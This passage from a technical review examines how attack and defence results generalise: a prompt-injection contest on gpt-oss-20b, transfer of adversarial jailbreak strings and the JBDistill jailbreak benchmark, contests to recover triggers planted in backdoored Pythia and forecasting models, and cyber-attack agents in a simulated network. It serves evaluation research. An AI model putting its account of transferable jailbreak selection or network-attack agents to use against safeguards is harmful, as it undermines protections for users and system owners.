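In March and April 2026, Jain and colleagues organised a contest called Security Arena, which kept the model the same and changed the tasks, the reverse of the replay. Teams submitted programs that directed gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, as attacker or defender. They developed the programs on ten scenarios, and the organisers scored the final versions on 21 others, the same tasks as in the study above. The final rounds consisted of 18,422 battles between attackers from 21 teams and defenders from 20, along with a baseline program in each role.

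The contest had two development rounds a day and 574 submissions in total, according to *Keeping 100k battles of untrusted agent code in their lane*, an account by Lambda, the cloud computing company that ran it. With so much feedback on ten scenarios, a team could easily have fitted its program to them.

The published results don't show how much any team's attack success fell on the withheld scenarios. Jain and colleagues list each team's defence results from the final, but no team's attack score on the development scenarios. Comparing attack scores from the development rounds and the final would be difficult anyway, because many attackers met different opponents in the final. In the development rounds, the ten best attackers at the time faced every defender, but the rest faced only the ten best defenders. In the final, every attacker faced every other team's defender. An attacker outside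 the top ten could therefore have had a higher success rate in the final because it met weaker opponents.

The rankings are the only published evidence of a change. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* reports that one team fell and another rose by at least 13 places between the public and final leaderboards. The team that fell had built an attacker that identified the type of scenario and then used a component specialised for it. The team that rose used one general approach for all scenarios. Lambda's explanation is that the specialised design had in effect memorised the public scenarios.

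That explanation is plausible, but it covers two cases and was offered after the results were known. If the two rankings of 22 entrants had been unrelated, about four entrants would have moved 13 places or more by chance. Only two did, which suggests that the rankings partly agreed.

Success on new scenarios with gpt-oss-20b is also weak evidence of success on other models. In a reference test of 50 battles per scenario, with gpt-oss-20b on both sides, the attacker won all 50 battles in a shipping-label task and 44 in a restocking task. The three commercial models together lost one of 45 battles in the shipping task and none of 45 in the restocking task. The difference was reversed in the password-protection task, where gpt-oss-20b lost 3 of 50 battles and Opus lost 9 of 15.

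### The re-test of "universal" strings

Before these experiments, researchers had disagreed about whether attacks transfer between language models. In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported that an automated search on open models could find text strings that made models comply with harmful requests, and that the strings also worked on other models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This led to a belief that such strings were universal.

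Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the search and tested the resulting strings on 13 open models. They call the strings triggers, although nobody had planted them in the models during training. They ran the search three times on each of three groups of models that Zou and colleagues had used successfully. They measured how much adding the string to a request increased the attack success rate. Another language model judged the responses, whereas Zou and colleagues had used a simple text match.

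The strings transferred inconsistently. Some worked on MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, but the average increase was zero on Llama-2-7B-Chat and two other models whose developers had trained them for safety using comparisons between better and worse responses. Strings made on such models transferred no better. Even between Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat, two sizes of the same model, strings that worked on one did not work on the other.

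Some of these failures had little to do with transfer, because the attack barely worked on the model used to develop it. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, two of the three strings failed on all 25 requests used in the search, and the average increase across the three was 4 percentage points. The third string must therefore have worked on about 3 requests.

When the search succeeded, the strings it produced were no less effective on new requests. Meade and colleagues tested strings developed on four models whose developers had used only example responses to train them to refuse harmful requests. On all four, the strings had a larger effect on 25 new requests than on the 25 used in the search, and they also worked on requests from other collections. However, the strings often lost most or all of their effect on other models.

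The re-test did not refute Zou and colleagues' measurements. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5-Turbo but found little transfer to GPT-4. They also said that strings that work on safety-trained models may exist. They objected that most runs of the search fail to find a good string, and that a string made on one group of models fails on most others. When they published the study in a journal as *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), they changed the abstract's conclusion from "not universal" to "not consistently transferable", which describes the results more accurately.

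### JBDistill: prompts selected on several models

Attacks can transfer much better if researchers keep only those that work on several development models. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to build a safety benchmark with a method called JBDistill.

1. They took 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, an existing benchmark.
2. They ran existing attack methods on these requests against four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and pooled the resulting prompts.
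3. They counted how many of the four models each prompt had beaten.
4. They kept the 500 prompts with the highest counts, breaking ties at random.

They then measured the average attack success rate on ten models they had not used in the selection. The table compares this rule with two other selection rules, a random choice from the same pool, and the best single attack method.

| Choice of 500 prompts | Average success on withheld models | Share of the 200 requests included |
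|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the pool | 53.1% | 95% |
| Best single attack method (PAP) | 69.9% | 98.5% |
| Highest counts | 81.8% | 77.5% |
| Best prompt for each request, then highest counts | 80.3% | 100% |
| Prompts spread evenly over the requests | 73.3% | 100% |

The highest-count rule scores 11.9 points higher than the strongest baseline, PAP, and 28.7 points higher than random choice. But it leaves out more than a fifth of the requests, probably the ones that models refuse most firmly. The even spread includes all the requests and scores only 3.4 points higher than PAP. Some of the 11.9-point gain may therefore come from choosing easier requests.

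The improvement over random choice follows from the same reasoning as the replay formula. Let p now be the probability that a prompt works on a randomly chosen model. Among prompts that have worked on k models, the expected success rate on another model is

E[pᵏ⁺¹] / E[pᵏ].

Suppose 30% of prompts work on nine models in ten and the other 70% work on three models in ten. A random prompt then succeeds 48% of the time. A prompt that has worked on one model succeeds on the next 64% of the time, and one that has worked on four succeeds 88% of the time. Each additional model removes more of the prompts that had worked only because of a peculiarity of one model. (The proportions are invented, and the formula assumes that the withheld models resemble the development models.)

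Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues found the same tendency in practice. Success on the withheld models rose with the number of development models and with the number of attack methods. They checked whether this success depended on having related models in both groups. When they removed the Llama models from development, the success rate on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell only from 93.8% to 93.6%. Removing the Gemma model lowered the rates on two withheld Gemma models by 1.6 and 0.6 points. However, a small advantage for related models can be hard to detect when prompts already succeed about 90% of the time or more.

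The results also don't depend on a few particular prompts. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues built a second benchmark with none of the original 500 prompts and used it to rank ten models from safest to least safe. The two benchmarks put 41 of the 45 possible pairs of models in the same order.

In a wider test on 13 withheld models, ten had a higher attack success rate than the average for the four development models. This is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems, because the development models included Llama-2-7B-Chat, an unusually cautious model that lowered their average.

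Transfer from the four development models to Llama3-8B-RR may also have failed almost completely. The paper's text reports a success rate above 60% on every withheld model, but one of its tables lists 7.0% for Llama3-8B-RR.

Selection explains only part of the difference between the 81.8% here and the 11.8% in the replay experiment, because prompts chosen at random from the JBDistill pool still succeeded 53.1% of the time. The JBDistill prompts were requests for harmful content in a chat, whereas the replayed sequences were attempts to manipulate newer models performing specific tasks. The talk *Current State of AI Agent Security* reports a transfer rate of 15% to 50%, depending on the model, for prompt attacks on AI agents by people in a month-long contest.

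Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues used the same 200 requests for selection and for the final test. A prompt could therefore have scored well because most models answer its request too readily, and the results do not show how well the selected style of attack would work on requests outside HarmBench.

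## Contests to recover hidden triggers

In the prompt-attack experiments, any text that made a model misbehave counted as a success. In contests to recover hidden triggers, participants receive a model and must try to reconstruct the specific pattern, or trigger, that activates a behaviour hidden in it. The organisers train the model to behave normally when its input doesn't contain the trigger. Researchers call the hidden behaviour and its trigger a trojan.

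Participants can run the model to check whether a proposed trigger produces the hidden behaviour, but only the organisers can tell whether it matches the trigger they planted. Participants therefore optimise a proxy, and a method can do very well on it without recovering any planted trigger.

The exact trigger is worth having. Suri, in *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge*, points out that it could help developers find the documents that planted it and keep them out of future training. (TrojAI, a contest series run by the US standards institute NIST, mainly asks whether a model contains a trojan at all, and tests the answers on withheld models.)

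### The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023

The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge used two Pythia language models, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Each contained 1,000 planted triggers, ten for each of 100 target strings. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) gives the example of an innocuous sentence about investing as the trigger and a computer command as the target. Participants received all the target strings, the triggers for 20 of them, and the model's weights from before and after the planting. They submitted 20 guesses at the triggers for each of the other 80 targets, according to CodaLab, which hosted the contest.

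The organisers scored the guesses in two ways. For the reverse-engineered attack success rate, or REASR, they ran each guess through the model and measured how closely the output matched the target. For recall, they compared the guesses with the planted triggers. Both scores use BLEU, a measure of how many words and short word sequences two texts share, with 1 for identical texts. If Yᵢ is the set of planted triggers for target i and Xᵢ the set of guesses, then

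Recallᵢ = (1/|Yᵢ|) · Σ max BLEU(x, y),

where the sum runs over the triggers y in Yᵢ and the maximum over the guesses x in Xᵢ. Each planted trigger thus gets the score of the guess that resembles it most.

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) compares several methods on the smaller model. UAT, PEZ and GBDA were baselines in the contest. GCG and ARCA are published search methods, and the winning team used an improved version of GCG.

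| Method | REASR | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| UAT | 0.030 | 0.131 |
| PEZ | 0.052 | 0.105 |
| GBDA | 0.056 | 0.116 |
| GCG, public code | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| ARCA, public code | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.987 | 0.167 |

On REASR, the winning team beat ARCA, the strongest of the other methods, by 0.63. But the team's recall was only 0 to 0.03 higher than that of random sentences written in the style of the released triggers, depending on the estimate used for the random sentences. Maloyan and colleagues put the recall of such sentences at 0.14 to 0.17, and Straznickas and colleagues at 0.14 to 0.16. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) gives about 0.14.

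The random sentences were chosen without using the model, like a blind baseline in membership inference. They score 0.14 because each planted trigger has 20 chances of a partial match, and ordinary sentences share many common words. The other five methods in the table scored lower, probably because their searches produced text that looks less like the planted sentences.

The contest ranked teams by the average of REASR and recall, which mostly hid the low recall. The winning team's average was 0.577. Raising REASR from 0 to 1 adds 0.5 to the average, while raising recall from the lowest value in the table (0.077) to the highest (0.167) adds only 0.045. Suri, who came 9th of 26 on the smaller model and 7th of 16 on the larger, raised his combined score from under 2% to 56%, by which time nearly all his guesses produced their targets. He then worked on recall and raised it from about 13% to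 16%, which is still the level that random sentences reach.

No team exceeded 17% recall. Straznickas and colleagues, who won the contest for the smaller model, conclude that nobody found the planted triggers. Participants knew this at the time because the leaderboard reported recall, and anyone could calculate it for the 20 targets with released triggers. If the organisers had scored only REASR, the contest would have looked almost completely solved.

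### Why so many inputs produce the target

The planted triggers are a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10⁴⁷ different strings of ten tokens. If only one string in 10⁴⁰ produced a given target (an invented figure), there would still be about ten million working triggers of that length, compared with the ten that the organisers planted. Maloyan likewise attributes the gap between REASR and recall to the number of possible triggers.

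Training the model on the planted triggers determines its output for those inputs but leaves its output for other inputs largely unconstrained. It may also make the targets easier to produce in general. While searching for inputs that produce one target, Suri often saw the model produce a different planted target.

The output also contains no clue to the right trigger. Nothing about a computer command suggests a sentence about investing, so if two inputs both produce the command, REASR can't show which one is the right trigger.

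Participants can't pick out the planted triggers by looking for the lowest loss on the target, because other inputs have lower losses. The loss is lower the more probable the target is after a given input. Straznickas and colleagues started their search at planted triggers, and on the smaller model of the final phase, it stayed there for only about a third of them. For the rest, changing the text made the target more likely, so a better search would tend to lead away from the planted triggers. Maloyan and colleagues tried several other measures, and none singled out the planted triggers either.

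A high REASR doesn't even show that the model contains a trojan. In another part of the same challenge, Straznickas and colleagues used a similar search to make Llama-2 models with no planted triggers begin their answers with chosen phrases. Finding an input that produces a suspicious command shows that the model can be made to produce it, which may also be true of many clean models.

Real audits would be harder still, because contest participants knew the hidden outputs and had the original model for comparison. Straznickas and colleagues add that recovering a trigger may sometimes be impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. According to Maloyan and colleagues, researchers have so far demonstrated this only for toy models.

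### From the development phase to the test phase

The contest had a three-month development phase, with five submissions allowed per day, and a five-day test phase, with five submissions allowed in total. For the test phase, the organisers planted new triggers for new targets in new copies of the models. In *TDC 2023 Update*, Mazeika (2023) warned participants that REASR might fall because the organisers had trained the new models to have fewer "negative examples", by which he apparently meant working triggers that nobody had planted.

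Straznickas and colleagues measured how much the smaller model had changed.

| Measurement | Development model | Test model |
|---|---|---|
| Planted triggers that the search could not improve | 5.5% | about 33% |
| Reduction in loss after 50 search steps from a planted trigger | 70% | 30% |

On the test model, the best teams still got nearly full marks on REASR, and recall stayed at the level of random sentences. REASR should have been lower and recall easier, because the planted triggers were closer to being the best inputs and the targets were harder to produce from a random start.

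In their accounts, participants compare the two models rather than any team's scores in the two phases. Any difference in scores would be hard to interpret because the triggers, the targets and the model all changed. The organisers also let teams adapt their methods during the test phase and gave them a score for each of the five submissions. A team whose REASR stayed high may have had a method that generalised well, or it may have retuned the method during the test phase.

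Straznickas and colleagues had the clearest drop from a team's own result to the official one. They measured a REASR of 100% on their own computers, but the leaderboard showed 97% and 98% for their two entries. They traced the difference to rounding in a low-precision number format, which changed the outputs slightly when the batch size changed. A similar discrepancy could also have affected CalibratedProbs in the Poisoned Chalice competition, although the drop for Straznickas and colleagues was small and they knew its cause.

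### The European Space Agency's trigger contest

The true triggers were much easier to recover in a contest that the European Space Agency ran on the data science site Kaggle from May to August 2025 (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026, *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*). The models forecast spacecraft telemetry, each taking 400 time steps of three sensor channels and predicting the next 400. The organisers trained one clean model and then fine-tuned it separately to make 45 test models, 44 with a hidden trigger and one without.

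A trigger was a short pattern of 75 time steps, such as a sine wave or a square pulse, in one or more channels. When someone adds it to the input, the model repeats the same pattern in its forecast. With X for the clean input, T for the trigger, and f_p and f_c for the poisoned and clean models,

f_p(X + T) ≈ f_c(X) + T.

The output here shows what the trigger looks like, unlike in the language models. Participants also knew the trigger's length and had the clean model. They could check a candidate by adding it to the input and seeing whether the forecast repeated it.

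To score each reconstruction, the organisers took the difference between the true and the proposed value at each of the 225 points (75 steps in three channels), divided it by the range of the trigger's values, and capped the result at 1. A team's score was the average over all points and triggers, so lower was better.

| Entry | Final error | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.173 | none |
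| Organisers' optimisation baseline | 0.150 | 42 minutes |
| Shared public notebook | 0.098 | 7 hours 9 minutes |
| ESA Sports (2nd place) | 0.051 | 1 hour 2 minutes |
| AmbrosM (1st place) | 0.044 | 13 hours 7 minutes |

An answer of all zeros scores fairly well because much of each trigger is empty. In the 30 triggers used for the final score, half of the channels were empty. The organisers' baseline, which searches for a pattern that the model repeats strongly, scored only 0.023 better than all zeros.

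Half of the 217 teams beat the all-zero answer, and 34%, or about 74 teams, beat the optimisation baseline. Kotowski and colleagues attribute this largely to a notebook shared publicly by one participant, MichaelHiggins212. The teams in places 15 to 30 had copied it, and only 14 teams did better, two of them by less than 0.0001. The 34% is therefore a poor measure of how many different methods beat the baseline, since it counts sixteen copies of the same solution separately.

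The best teams' gains reflect better reconstruction. AmbrosM's patterns were close to the true ones in nearly every case, including a random oscillation that no one could have guessed from familiar shapes. Extra computation doesn't explain the gains. ESA Sports took only about 1.5 times as long as the organisers' baseline and a seventh as long as the shared notebook, but its error was about half the notebook's.

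### Where the proxy still misled

Participants could also mistake wrong inputs to the forecasting models for the real triggers. The simplest example is an all-zero trigger, which changes neither the input nor the forecast, so the model "repeats" it perfectly. A method that only checks how faithfully the forecast copies the candidate would return zeros for every model. The leading teams avoided this by also rewarding candidates that changed the forecast a lot.

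This correction causes trouble when the right answer is zero, as it was for the one model without a trigger. ESA Sports found that its method never settled on an answer for that model and set the values to zero by hand. Any non-zero value there counted as a full error, so a made-up pattern in all three channels would have added 1/30, or 0.033, to the team's final score and dropped the team from second place to seventh.

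Kotowski and colleagues found a subtler problem with timing. Some models responded almost equally well to slightly shifted copies of their trigger, which led all three leading teams to misplace one of the wave patterns. A shifted copy can score as badly as an answer of all zeros. Suppose the trigger is a rectangular pulse ten steps wide in one channel. A perfect copy that starts five steps late is wrong at ten points, five at each end. The all-zero answer is also wrong at ten points, so both get an error of 10/225, or 0.044. Yet a participant would see the model respond well to the shifted pulse and not at all to the zeros. The organisers left out triggers with severe forms of this problem but kept ten with milder forms.

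### Fifteen public triggers and thirty private ones

During the contest, the public leaderboard showed each team's average error on 15 of the triggers. The other 30 determined the final ranking. Participants did not know which triggers were in each set. The organisers limited submissions to three a day to keep teams from overfitting to the public set.

The public score averages only fifteen triggers, so choosing the best of several submissions can noticeably inflate it. Teams made 1,520 submissions, or seven each on average. Suppose a team's seven variants are equally good, and their errors on a single trigger vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, a figure invented for illustration. The public score then has a standard error of 0.05/√15, or 0.013, and the best variant would look about 0.017 better than it is. That is more than the 0.007 gap between the top two teams in the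 final ranking.

Kotowski and colleagues report the teams' scores only on the private triggers and don't report changes in rank, so how much scores worsened from public to private is unknown. They do list the lowest error that any submission achieved on each trigger, which averages 0.0105 for the public triggers and 0.0156 for the private ones. This difference could come from tuning to the public leaderboard or from slightly easier public triggers, and at about 1.6 standard errors it could also be chance. The winner, AmbrosM, shows no sign of such tuning, having the best reconstruction, counting ties, for 2 of the 15 public triggers and 12 of the 30 private ones.

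The order of the top five teams is also less certain than Kotowski and colleagues claim. They call it indisputable, based on a statistical test that treats all 6,750 values in the private triggers as independent data points. But errors within a trigger are correlated. If a team gets the height of a square wave wrong, for example, that one mistake affects dozens of values. Treating each trigger as a single observation would make the standard errors √225, or 15, times as large. The correct standard errors are probably somewhere in between.

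It is also uncertain how well the methods would work on other models. Participants had access to all 45 test models and uploaded their answers rather than a program, so they could adjust their approach to individual models, as ESA Sports did. All 45 models came from the same clean model, and their triggers were the same length. The organisers describe the contest as a first step and recommend more complex triggers and many more models.

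### Telling a poor proxy from overfitting

A team's score can overstate what it has found if the score is a misleading proxy or if the team tuned its method to a small public test. A misleading proxy produces a gap between two scores on the same examples. In the language-model contest, a team could check for this gap without any withheld data by reaching a high REASR on the 20 targets with released triggers and then comparing its guesses with those triggers. Detecting overfitting requires comparing the same score on two sets of examples, such as the errors on the public and private telemetry triggers.

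More public triggers would have made the Kaggle leaderboard harder to overfit, but more target strings would not have helped the teams in the language-model contest, because each new target would also have had many working triggers. Those teams needed other evidence to distinguish planted triggers from accidental ones, and it is not clear that the models contained any they could use.

Researchers can still make the comparisons missing from both contests. In December 2023, Mazeika announced the release of the Trojan Detection Challenge's withheld triggers and models, so anyone can run one fixed method on the models from both phases and calculate its REASR and recall for each phase. Kaggle still accepts late entries to the telemetry contest, and five of the 14 leading teams have published their solutions there. Resubmitting those solutions would show how their errors differ between the 15 public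 triggers and the 30 private ones.

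## Cyber-attack agents trained on one simulated network

In a 2026 study, researchers trained attacking programs on a small simulated network, gave its machines new addresses, and measured how often the attacks still succeeded. The addresses were the only change, whereas the organisers of the Trojan Detection Challenge changed several things at once between its two phases. A machine's address is only a label, so a program that had learned how to attack the network should have done equally well with new addresses.

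### One network, six sets of addresses

The study used NetSecGame, a simulator that Rigaki, Lukàš and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Out of the Cage*. The simulated network has five office computers in one subnet (a group of machines with related addresses) and five servers in another. The attacking program, or agent, starts on a randomly chosen office computer and wins if it gets a particular piece of data to a machine outside the network within 100 steps. At each step it chooses one of five types of action, such as searching for machines or copying data.

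The agents trained on five address assignments and were tested on a sixth. All six had the same layout, firewall rules, goal and available actions. Rigaki and colleagues had already built address shuffling into the simulator, reasoning that real attackers usually attack a network only once and so gain nothing by remembering its addresses.

With this design, a harder test can't explain a drop in success. An agent that picks its actions at random showed much the same mix of actions over time under old and new addresses, which confirmed this. It won 6.0% of its attempts on the sixth assignment. In the Poisoned Chalice competition, by contrast, the move to Mellum changed the model and possibly the files.

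However, the same researchers designed the agents and ran the test. They withheld the sixth assignment from the agents' training but could have looked at it themselves. The scores are therefore participant-side results by the definitions used here.

### What each agent could learn

The first family of agents uses conventional reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to rewards. Two versions of an agent called DQN describe each possible action with twelve numbers, such as how many services the target machine runs and whether the agent already controls it. None of these numbers is an address. A third agent, DDQN, receives the whole situation as text, including addresses. A small language model converts this text into a list of numbers called an embedding.

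The methods in the second family are meant to cope with new networks. The conceptual agent replaces each address with a description of the machine's role, then learns by trial and error from those descriptions. MAML and Reptile use the same twelve numbers as DQN, but they are trained to find a starting point from which they can adjust quickly. Both also practised on the sixth assignment, where MAML had 150 practice attempts before its 350 scored ones, so that assignment was partly development data for these two agents.

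The third family uses gpt-oss-120b, an open language model. The ReAct agent gives it the rules, the current situation and the last ten actions, and asks for the next action. The agent had no training on any of the networks. LLM-BERT also uses the language model to analyze the situation, but smaller models choose the action. The researchers trained these smaller models on records of ReAct's play on the five training assignments.

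### Success before and after reassignment

The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Agent | On training assignments | On the withheld assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Random | not reported | 6.0 ± 2.4 |
| DQN, one memory store | 25.2 ± 9.8 (trained on one assignment only) | 2.1 ± 2.4 |
| DQN, extra store for successes | 35.4 ± 1.7 (trained on one assignment only) | 2.5 ± 3.1 |
| DDQN | 100 during training | 0 |
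| Conceptual | about 95 at the end of most training runs | 65.5 ± 4.8 |
| MAML | 35 to 42 at the end of training | 40.0 ± 0.9 |
| Reptile | unstable | 2.8 ± 1.5 |
| ReAct | varied between assignments | 95.1 |
| LLM-BERT | 52.2 | 51.6 ± 3.2 |

The "±" values measure different things. LLM-BERT's ±3.2 is the standard error of a success rate over 250 attempts. ReAct's ±22 is the standard deviation of individual wins and losses. The researchers take it as a sign of instability, but any agent that wins 95% of the time has that standard deviation. ReAct won 250 of 263 attempts, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 92% to 97% for its success rate.

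LLM-BERT's success rate hardly changed on the withheld address assignment, and the researchers call its performance loss minimal. But its wins took an average of 29.2 steps there, compared with 12.9 on a training assignment. The success rate doesn't show this slowdown because any win within 100 steps counts the same.

The conceptual agent appears to lose about 30 points. Some of that loss may be selection bias, because the researchers stopped four of its five training runs as soon as the measured success rate reached 95%. The first measurement to reach a threshold tends to overstate the true success rate.

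Its average reward is also not comparable with the others. The common rule gives 100 points for a win and subtracts one per step, so an agent that wins 65.5% of its attempts and uses 67 steps on average should score about −2 at best. The study's summary lists 62.0, a tenth of the 620.8 the agent earned under its own training rewards, which gave 1,000 points for a win. ReAct is listed at 63.9, but its lead is much larger than that 1.9-point gap.

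### Did the agents memorise addresses?

The clearest evidence of memorised addresses comes from DDQN. The researchers plotted its embeddings of situations from the same network under four address ranges, and the embeddings formed four separate clusters, one for each range. The agent therefore represented two situations very differently even when only their addresses differed, and it could apply little of what it had learned about one to the other. It relied on addresses much as attacks on WikiMIA rely on dates.

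The researchers also compared what the agents did at each step. For every step t, they took the attempts still running and calculated

P(a | t) = (running attempts that choose action type a at step t) / (all running attempts at step t).

In a successful attack, the agent searches the network, takes control of machines, and then copies the data out. An agent that can no longer follow this sequence keeps searching. On the held-out assignment, DQN, DDQN and Reptile mostly kept searching until time ran out. ReAct and the conceptual agent still went through the phases in order, and MAML did so only partly.

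This analysis shows where an attack stalls, but it can't show that addresses caused the stall. DQN is the best example, because the twelve numbers it receives contain no addresses. It therefore can't have memorised addresses, and it should value the same actions equally in two situations that differ only in their addresses. Yet its reported success rate was 28 points lower under reassignment, on average across the two versions.

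That comparison changed the number of training assignments as well as the addresses. The higher figures come from agents trained and tested on a single assignment, and the lower ones from agents trained on five and tested on a sixth. In an examination of its behaviour, the one-store version did worse than the random agent on an assignment it had trained on, and about as badly on the withheld one. DQN therefore probably failed to learn a usable strategy from five assignments, rather than learning one that didn't transfer.

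DDQN's fall from 100% to 0% is also hard to interpret, because the finished agent won no attempts on a training assignment in the behavioural analysis either. It had trained on the five assignments one after another, so later training may have overwritten what it had learned earlier. Such overwriting would still fit the embedding plot, because an agent that treats each address range as a separate problem has to relearn the task every time. The agent may instead have needed the random actions that training includes and testing leaves out. Testing the finished agent on each of the five training assignments would help to separate these explanations.

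Comparing MAML with DQN doesn't show how much practice on the new network helps. MAML won 40% with the same twelve inputs, but it also trained for 100,000 attempts, versus DQN's 5,000. Reptile trained as much as MAML and also practiced on the new network, but still did worse than random.

### The language model's lead and its cost

ReAct scored 95.1%, 30 points above the conceptual agent, the best of the agents trained in the simulator. ReAct never trained on the training addresses, so it couldn't have memorised them. It chooses each step using the addresses it finds during the attack.

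The agent's prompts, however, came from the work of Rigaki and colleagues, who had run experiments in the same simulator to choose the best agent design. The simulator's code is public, so it may also have been in gpt-oss-120b's training data. The high score shows that the agent can handle new addresses in a simulator its designers knew well.

The withheld assignment may also have suited it. ReAct's success varied considerably across the other five, although it had no training that could favour any of them. In the records collected to train LLM-BERT, ReAct won 142 attempts on one assignment and 199 on another. If it made the same number of attempts on each, the standard deviation of its success rate across assignments was about 12% of the average. As with a single withheld model, the result on the sixth assignment is weak evidence of the result on a seventh.

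ReAct also needs far more computation per decision than the trained agents. It calls a model with about 120 billion parameters twice per step, once to analyse the situation and once to choose an action. An attempt averages 31 steps, so it takes roughly 60 calls. DQN chooses actions with a three-layer network. The conceptual agent also needs little computation to run, but it first needed 331,000 training attempts. The researchers rate the computation each agent uses at run time only on a scale from low to high, so the study can't show how well the less demanding agents would do with an equal amount of computation.

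In 12 of its 13 losses, ReAct got stuck and used up its allowance of invalid actions. It also repeated actions more often in its losses than in its wins. Losing attempts lasted about 97 steps, so each cost about three times as much as an average attempt. A simple check that blocks repeated or invalid actions might prevent many of these losses. LLM-BERT also repeated actions, and it lost nearly half its attempts.

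### Changes other than addresses

An agent that copes with new addresses may still fail when something else changes. Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Capture the Flags* with security puzzles in which an agent must recover hidden text from a program. They rewrote 16 puzzles without changing the solutions and gave them to 13 language-model agent set-ups, with 1,040 attempts for each kind of rewriting.

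| Change to the puzzle | Solved |
|---|---|
| None | 98.0% |
| Every name in the program replaced | 97.3% |
| Several kinds of useless code and comments added | 64.0% |
| Names replaced and useless material added | 55.7% |
| Program heavily disguised by a separate tool | 28.4% |

Replacing names is the closest equivalent to changing addresses, and it made almost no difference. The other changes had large effects, even though the underlying puzzle was the same. The 98.0% is high partly because Honarvar and colleagues chose puzzles that earlier models could already solve reliably. In 97.9% of the failures, the agent ran out of its text allowance, so a larger allowance might have recovered some of the loss.

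Labels can also matter for defending programs. The CAGE Challenge is a public contest for programs that protect a simulated network. In *Beyond CAGE*, Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022) retested their own six entries on slightly altered versions of the contest's network. The scores below are total penalties for three of those entries, so values closer to zero are better.

| Defender | Contest network | Four office computers swapped | Two servers swapped | Extra routes for the attacker |
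|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Ensemble (2nd in the contest) | −57.1 | −166.2 | −172.3 | −71.2 |
| Transfer Learning (8th) | −69.9 | −131.9 | −132.4 | −87.6 |
| Tuned PPO (10th) | −73.4 | −95.2 | −165.6 | −74.3 |

Multi-Ensemble led Tuned PPO by 16.3 points on the contest network. It trailed by 71.0 points on a network with different office computers and by 6.7 on one with different servers, and it led by only 3.1 on one with extra routes. These three networks were not much harder in themselves, because a simple defender that only resets machines after an alert scored within a few per cent of its original result on all of them.

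Wolk and colleagues had expected a loss, because each position in a defender's input always refers to the same machine. But the swaps also changed the machines' operating systems and, in the first case, the attacker's route. The defenders had learned to place decoys that work only on particular operating systems, and after a swap those decoys no longer suited the machines. The results therefore can't separate the effect of memorising machines from the effect of unsuitable decoys. A test that changed only the machines' addresses could separate them.

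Changing a network's size can also reduce defenders' performance. In *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), adding one machine hardly affected defenders trained on the original network, but adding eight caused them difficulty. A larger network gives an attacker more openings, so some of the drop in performance would have occurred even without overfitting.

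All six NetSecGame assignments describe the same ten machines, and no defender in the study learns from the attacks. The results therefore provide no evidence about real networks or ones with a different layout. Newer simulators have started to vary the network itself. *NASimJax* (2026) draws a different network for each attempt, and agents trained on sparsely connected networks also did better on networks denser than any they had seen. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) generates 30 variants from one network and notes that reinforcement-learning researchers rarely test agents on problems other than the one used for training.

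The easiest way to extend the NetSecGame study would be to test the agents on more address assignments. According to Stratosphere IPS's *NetSecGame v0.2.0* announcement, researchers can now reproduce any random assignment by giving the simulator the same starting number. They could score every trained agent on the five training assignments and on, say, fifty new ones. The difference between the two averages would measure the loss from new addresses, and the spread among the fifty would show how much the original result depended on which single assignment the researchers chose for testing.

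## How much overfitting do reused test sets cause?

In the CVPR 2026 challenge on driving models, teams could refine their attacks using scores from the same test that decided the final ranking. Two large studies from 2019, one of image benchmarks and one of data science contests, found little sign that such reuse inflates scores in practice, although in theory it can inflate them badly. These findings apply only partly to attack benchmarks, because attack benchmarks differ from the tests studied.

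### Fixed methods and adaptive ones

Suppose that organisers measure the success rates of k methods on n items, and that the authors fixed all k methods before anyone ran the test. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound on the error:

P(at least one measured rate is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n).

For a single method, a result called Hoeffding's inequality limits this probability to 2·exp(−2ε²n). The probability that at least one of k methods goes wrong can't exceed the sum of the k separate probabilities, which gives the factor k. If δ is the acceptable risk of such an error, solving for ε gives

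ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / 2n).

With 1,000 items and a risk of 5%, ε is 4.3 percentage points for one method, 6.4 for 100 methods and 7.3 for 1,000. The number of methods matters little because only its logarithm enters the formula. (This limits the largest error among all k methods, whereas the earlier best-of-k calculation gave the winner's expected error.)

The bound no longer holds under adaptive reuse, when a team designs a method after seeing earlier scores, because the test items have then influenced the method. The bound holds again if it counts every method the team might have submitted after any possible series of scores. Suppose the team learns only whether each submission beat chance. There is one possible first submission, two possible second ones and four possible third ones, for a total of 2ᵏ − 1 after k rounds. For 100 submissions on 1,000 items, ε rises from 6.4 points to about 19.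 More detailed scores increase the number of possible submissions and so weaken the guarantee.

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) expresses the same difference in terms of how much data is needed. For a given accuracy, the number of test items must grow with the logarithm of the number of methods if the methods are fixed in advance, but it may have to grow in direct proportion to the number of methods if they are adaptive. Using a fresh test set for every submission would solve the problem but require far more data. By the formulas in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019), measuring 100 fixed methods to within 2 points, with a 5% risk of a larger error, takes about 10,400 items if they share a test set and over a million if each method gets a fresh one.

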